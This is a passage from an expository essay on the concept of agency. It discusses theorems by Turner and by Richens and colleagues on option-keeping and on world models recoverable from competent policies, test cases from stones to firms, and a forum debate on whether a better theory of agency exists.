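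If we treat a stone as an agent with constant utility, rearranging its equal rewards changes nothing, so there is only one $R'$, and under it left and right are equally good. The inequality becomes $0 \ge 0$, which is true but gives us no reason to expect one outcome over another. A stone can roll into a hole and so lose every other resting place on the hillside. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from "stones are agents" and "agents keep their options open" that stones avoid holes.

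A rubber-stamp function doesn't help either, because we can't write one until we know what the stone will do.

### Recovering a model of the world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if a system is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, one can use its policy to estimate the probability of each possible next state, for each state and action. They call this estimate a world model.

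They make these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its probabilities don't change over time, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The system can see which state it is in, and it doesn't act at random.
- The system accepts goals. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The number $n$ is the goal's depth.
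- For every goal of that depth, the system's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance that any policy could have.

The proof works by offering the system a series of bets. Suppose a robot sometimes slips when it drives up a ramp, and we want to know its probability $p$ of reaching the top. We give it a goal it can meet in two ways. It can raise its left arm and then reach the top at most $k$ times in ten tries, or raise its right arm and then reach the top more than $k$ times in ten tries. The arm it raises shows which result it is betting on.

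If $p$ is 0.7, the chance of at most six successes is about 35 per cent, and the chance of at most seven is about 62 per cent. An optimal robot therefore raises its right arm for every $k$ up to 6 and its left arm from 7 onwards. Someone who sees it switch arms at 7 can estimate $p$ as 7/10 without watching the robot on the ramp.

A less capable robot may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate worse. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat p$ always satisfies

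$$|\hat p - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

A goal with ten attempts has depth 21, because each attempt takes two sub-goals and raising an arm takes one more. The table shows the largest possible error for $p = 0.7$.

| Attempts | Goal depth | Robot at least 90% as successful as the best policy | Robot at least 10% as successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
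| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

If a robot does at least a tenth as well as possible on very long goals, its policy must encode $p$ quite accurately, even if the robot usually fails. But Richens and colleagues prove that when a system pursues only goals it must meet at the very next step, nobody can recover anything about the probabilities from its optimal policy. Such a system has to pick the action most likely to work, but it doesn't need to represent how likely that action is to work.

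Few real systems would do reasonably well on *every* goal of a given depth, so the researchers also trained a program in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The program failed completely at some goals of every depth they tested. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the program learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes several of the assumptions. It shows that choices between two sequences of successes and failures are enough, whereas the bet with ten attempts is a choice among 1,024. If an optimal robot would rather bet on succeeding twice in a row than on failing once, then $p^2 \ge 1-p$, so $p$ is at least about 0.62. The version for systems that act at random requires $\delta$ to be below one half, because a robot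 that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise does at least half as well as possible, yet nothing can be inferred from its choice of arm.

He also proves that the result holds when the system can't see which state it is in, even if all states look the same to it. This is because the goals still concern the real states, so a robot that bets well has to bet according to the real $p$, even if it never finds out whether it won. If the goals concerned only what the robot sees, and everything looked the same, its policy could meet them all without depending on $p$.

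None of this shows that the system consults a model when it plans. Richens and colleagues claim only that its policy contains the information. That is still more than some older results established. According to Richens and colleagues, the good regulator theorem of 1970 shows that certain controllers have deterministic policies, although it is reputed to prove that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. A deterministic policy is not enough for having a model, because doing the same thing in every state is a deterministic policy, and a stone would then have a model too.

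### The five cases

None of the five test cases meets the assumptions exactly, but some come much closer than others.

| Case | Can somebody give it different goals? | Does it manage multi-step goals? | Can we infer a world model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes, by turning the dial, but each goal is a single temperature | No | No |
| Bacterium | No, it looks for food whatever anyone asks | Not on request | No |
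| Firm | Yes, its owners and customers can | Often, within its own trade | Roughly, for the part of the world it deals with |
| Stone, thermostat and stranger | Only the stranger takes requests | Only where the stranger can manage alone | Not for the three as a whole |

The thermostat is a useful case because it accepts goals. It heats whenever the room is below the setting, whether in a draughty cottage or a well-insulated flat, so nobody can work out from this rule how fast a particular house loses heat.

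Unlike many of the earlier tests, this one distinguishes the trio from the stranger. The stranger would succeed if asked only to wave. But suppose the goal is for the stranger to wave while the thermostat heats a room that is already warm. A trio whose members could coordinate would manage this easily, but the real thermostat will never heat a warm room. The trio's failure rate $\delta$ is therefore 1, and the bound no longer limits the error.

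### What the word adds

We can remove the word "agent" from both theorems without losing anything. Turner and colleagues' result concerns optimal policies for most rearrangements of a reward function. Richens and colleagues' result concerns policies that do nearly as well as possible on all goals up to a certain depth. The proofs use the range of goals, the level of competence and how far ahead the system looks, and they don't need the further premise that the system is an agent. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a language model built to simulate AI agents' environments, cites Richens and colleagues' result as proof that world models are necessary for "general-purpose agents", though the proof relies only on the "general-purpose" part of that phrase.

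The two theorems also rest on different assumptions. A chess program has one goal, so nobody can offer it the bets about the ramp, but it may well keep its options open because that helps it win. A robot that competently carries out any instruction might have an excellent world model and still walk straight to its off switch if told to. Knowing only that both are agents therefore doesn't tell us which inference to draw about each.

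This suggests several ways to go on using the concept, or to stop using it.

Agents can be treated as a loose cluster of things that tend to share certain properties, such as learning, planning and steering towards narrow targets, without a sharp definition. A dog and a large company are then clear cases, while a thermostat is either a very weak agent or not one, and the difference matters little. The word keeps some content, because learning that something is an agent makes each of these properties more likely. A reply to the forum post *agency is not a natural kind* makes a stronger claim, about whether agency is a grouping that reflects how the world is divided up, as gold is. It argues that if usefulness within science is enough to make something a natural kind, agency may have as good a claim as many concepts in biology.

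However, an inference from a cluster of traits is only as reliable as the correlations between them. Animals that plan usually also learn and protect themselves, because evolution produced all three traits together. But an engineer can build a route planner that neither learns nor protects itself. Such inferences are therefore least reliable for new kinds of machine, which people in agent foundations most want to understand.

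Others would split agency into separate capacities. One scheme lists four: having goals, knowing the situation, planning, and being able to carry out plans. A person has them together, but many familiar arrangements divide them. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies the knowledge, plans and skill, while the patient's wishes supply the goal. A map application plans a route to wherever the driver wants to go. In a firm, the goal may be a legal duty to shareholders, the board does much of the planning, and the staff carry out the plans. One can ask where the firm's plans come from and what would happen if the board wanted something else, rather than argue about whether the firm is really an agent.

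However, many systems don't divide up so neatly. A person driving across town revises her route as she meets traffic, so her planning and her acting are hard to separate. The post *orthogonality is expensive* discusses machine-learning systems that learn directly which actions earn reward, with no separate parts for goals, knowledge and planning. Developers often prefer them because they are cheaper to run, but a system trained for one reward may do very badly when given another. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also shows that behaviour alone doesn't determine how much of it to attribute to the goal and how much to the planning. And splitting agency into separate capacities doesn't stop somebody from ascribing a goal to the stone. It helps only if at least some of the capacities are harder to ascribe than agency was.

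The most drastic proposal is to drop the word "agent" and name the property that matters. Engineers could ask how many steps ahead a machine plans, how wide a range of tasks it can do, and whether it would resist being switched off, instead of whether it is an agent. This proposal fits the theorems best, since they are already stated in terms of specific properties.

But the replacement terms need definitions too. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists several things that people now call world models, including video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. Richens and colleagues distinguish their sense from one in which a world model represents only the present state and predicts nothing. If "agent" is too vague, replacing it with "system with a world model" will help only if the speaker also says which kind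 of world model they mean.

### Whether a better theory is waiting

*We are confused about agency* similarly advises researchers who want AI to be safe to name the narrower thing that confuses them, instead of declaring that everyone is confused about agency. They might ask how a system could reliably let others correct it, or how to build a powerful learner whose knowledge people can read. A general theory of agency might solve neither problem, because even a machine designed on sound theoretical principles can become opaque once it starts learning.

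A commenter called this a bad model of how science progresses. Before Einstein, physicists had many equations about space and time that made accurate predictions. The commenter thinks it would have been a mistake to tell them that they weren't confused about space and time and should stick to the specific problems in front of them. Researchers should likewise, in the commenter's view, treat the clearest anomalies in expected utility theory as clues to a theory that would change how we think about agency altogether.

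The researcher replied that expected utility maximisation works quite well for ideal agents, but that there is no particular reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited time and memory. Different models may suit different aspects of them. The researcher also thought Einstein was a poor example, because Einstein was responding to a specific problem about the speed of light, and because science outside physics seldom advances by replacing one elegant theory with another. In the researcher's view, making AI safe is more like landing on the moon, where people mostly had to overcome particular obstacles.

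Another participant used the moon landing analogy to argue that AI safety research is at about the stage of the rocket equation, with most of the science still to come. The participant held that flaws in a theory usually do mean a better one exists, and that the better theory contains the old one as a special case. A theory of limited agents should therefore become the theory of ideal agents as the limits disappear. The researcher correctly answered that any such theory would have to meet this condition, which doesn't show that such a theory exists.

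Another critic questioned whether having many useful concepts shows that we have the fundamental ones. After Linnaeus, biologists could classify species and might have thought they were no longer confused about life, but they didn't yet have Darwin's explanation of where species come from.

The main disagreement is about whether limited agents have a clean theory, and the theorems in this section provide a little evidence. Richens and colleagues' bound applies to limited systems, and its error shrinks to zero as the goals get longer, so it connects limited agents with ideal ones. But it addresses only one question, for a simple kind of environment. Turner and colleagues' main theorems still cover only optimal policies, and they leave the policies that real machines learn to later work. The results so far are a patchwork, as the researcher would expect. This hardly settles the disagreement,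 because physics and biology also looked like patchworks shortly before somebody unified them.

Researchers can be specific while they look for a better theory of agency. A new theory would have to agree with these theorems wherever their assumptions hold, and that will be easier to check if the assumptions are written down without relying on the word "agent".
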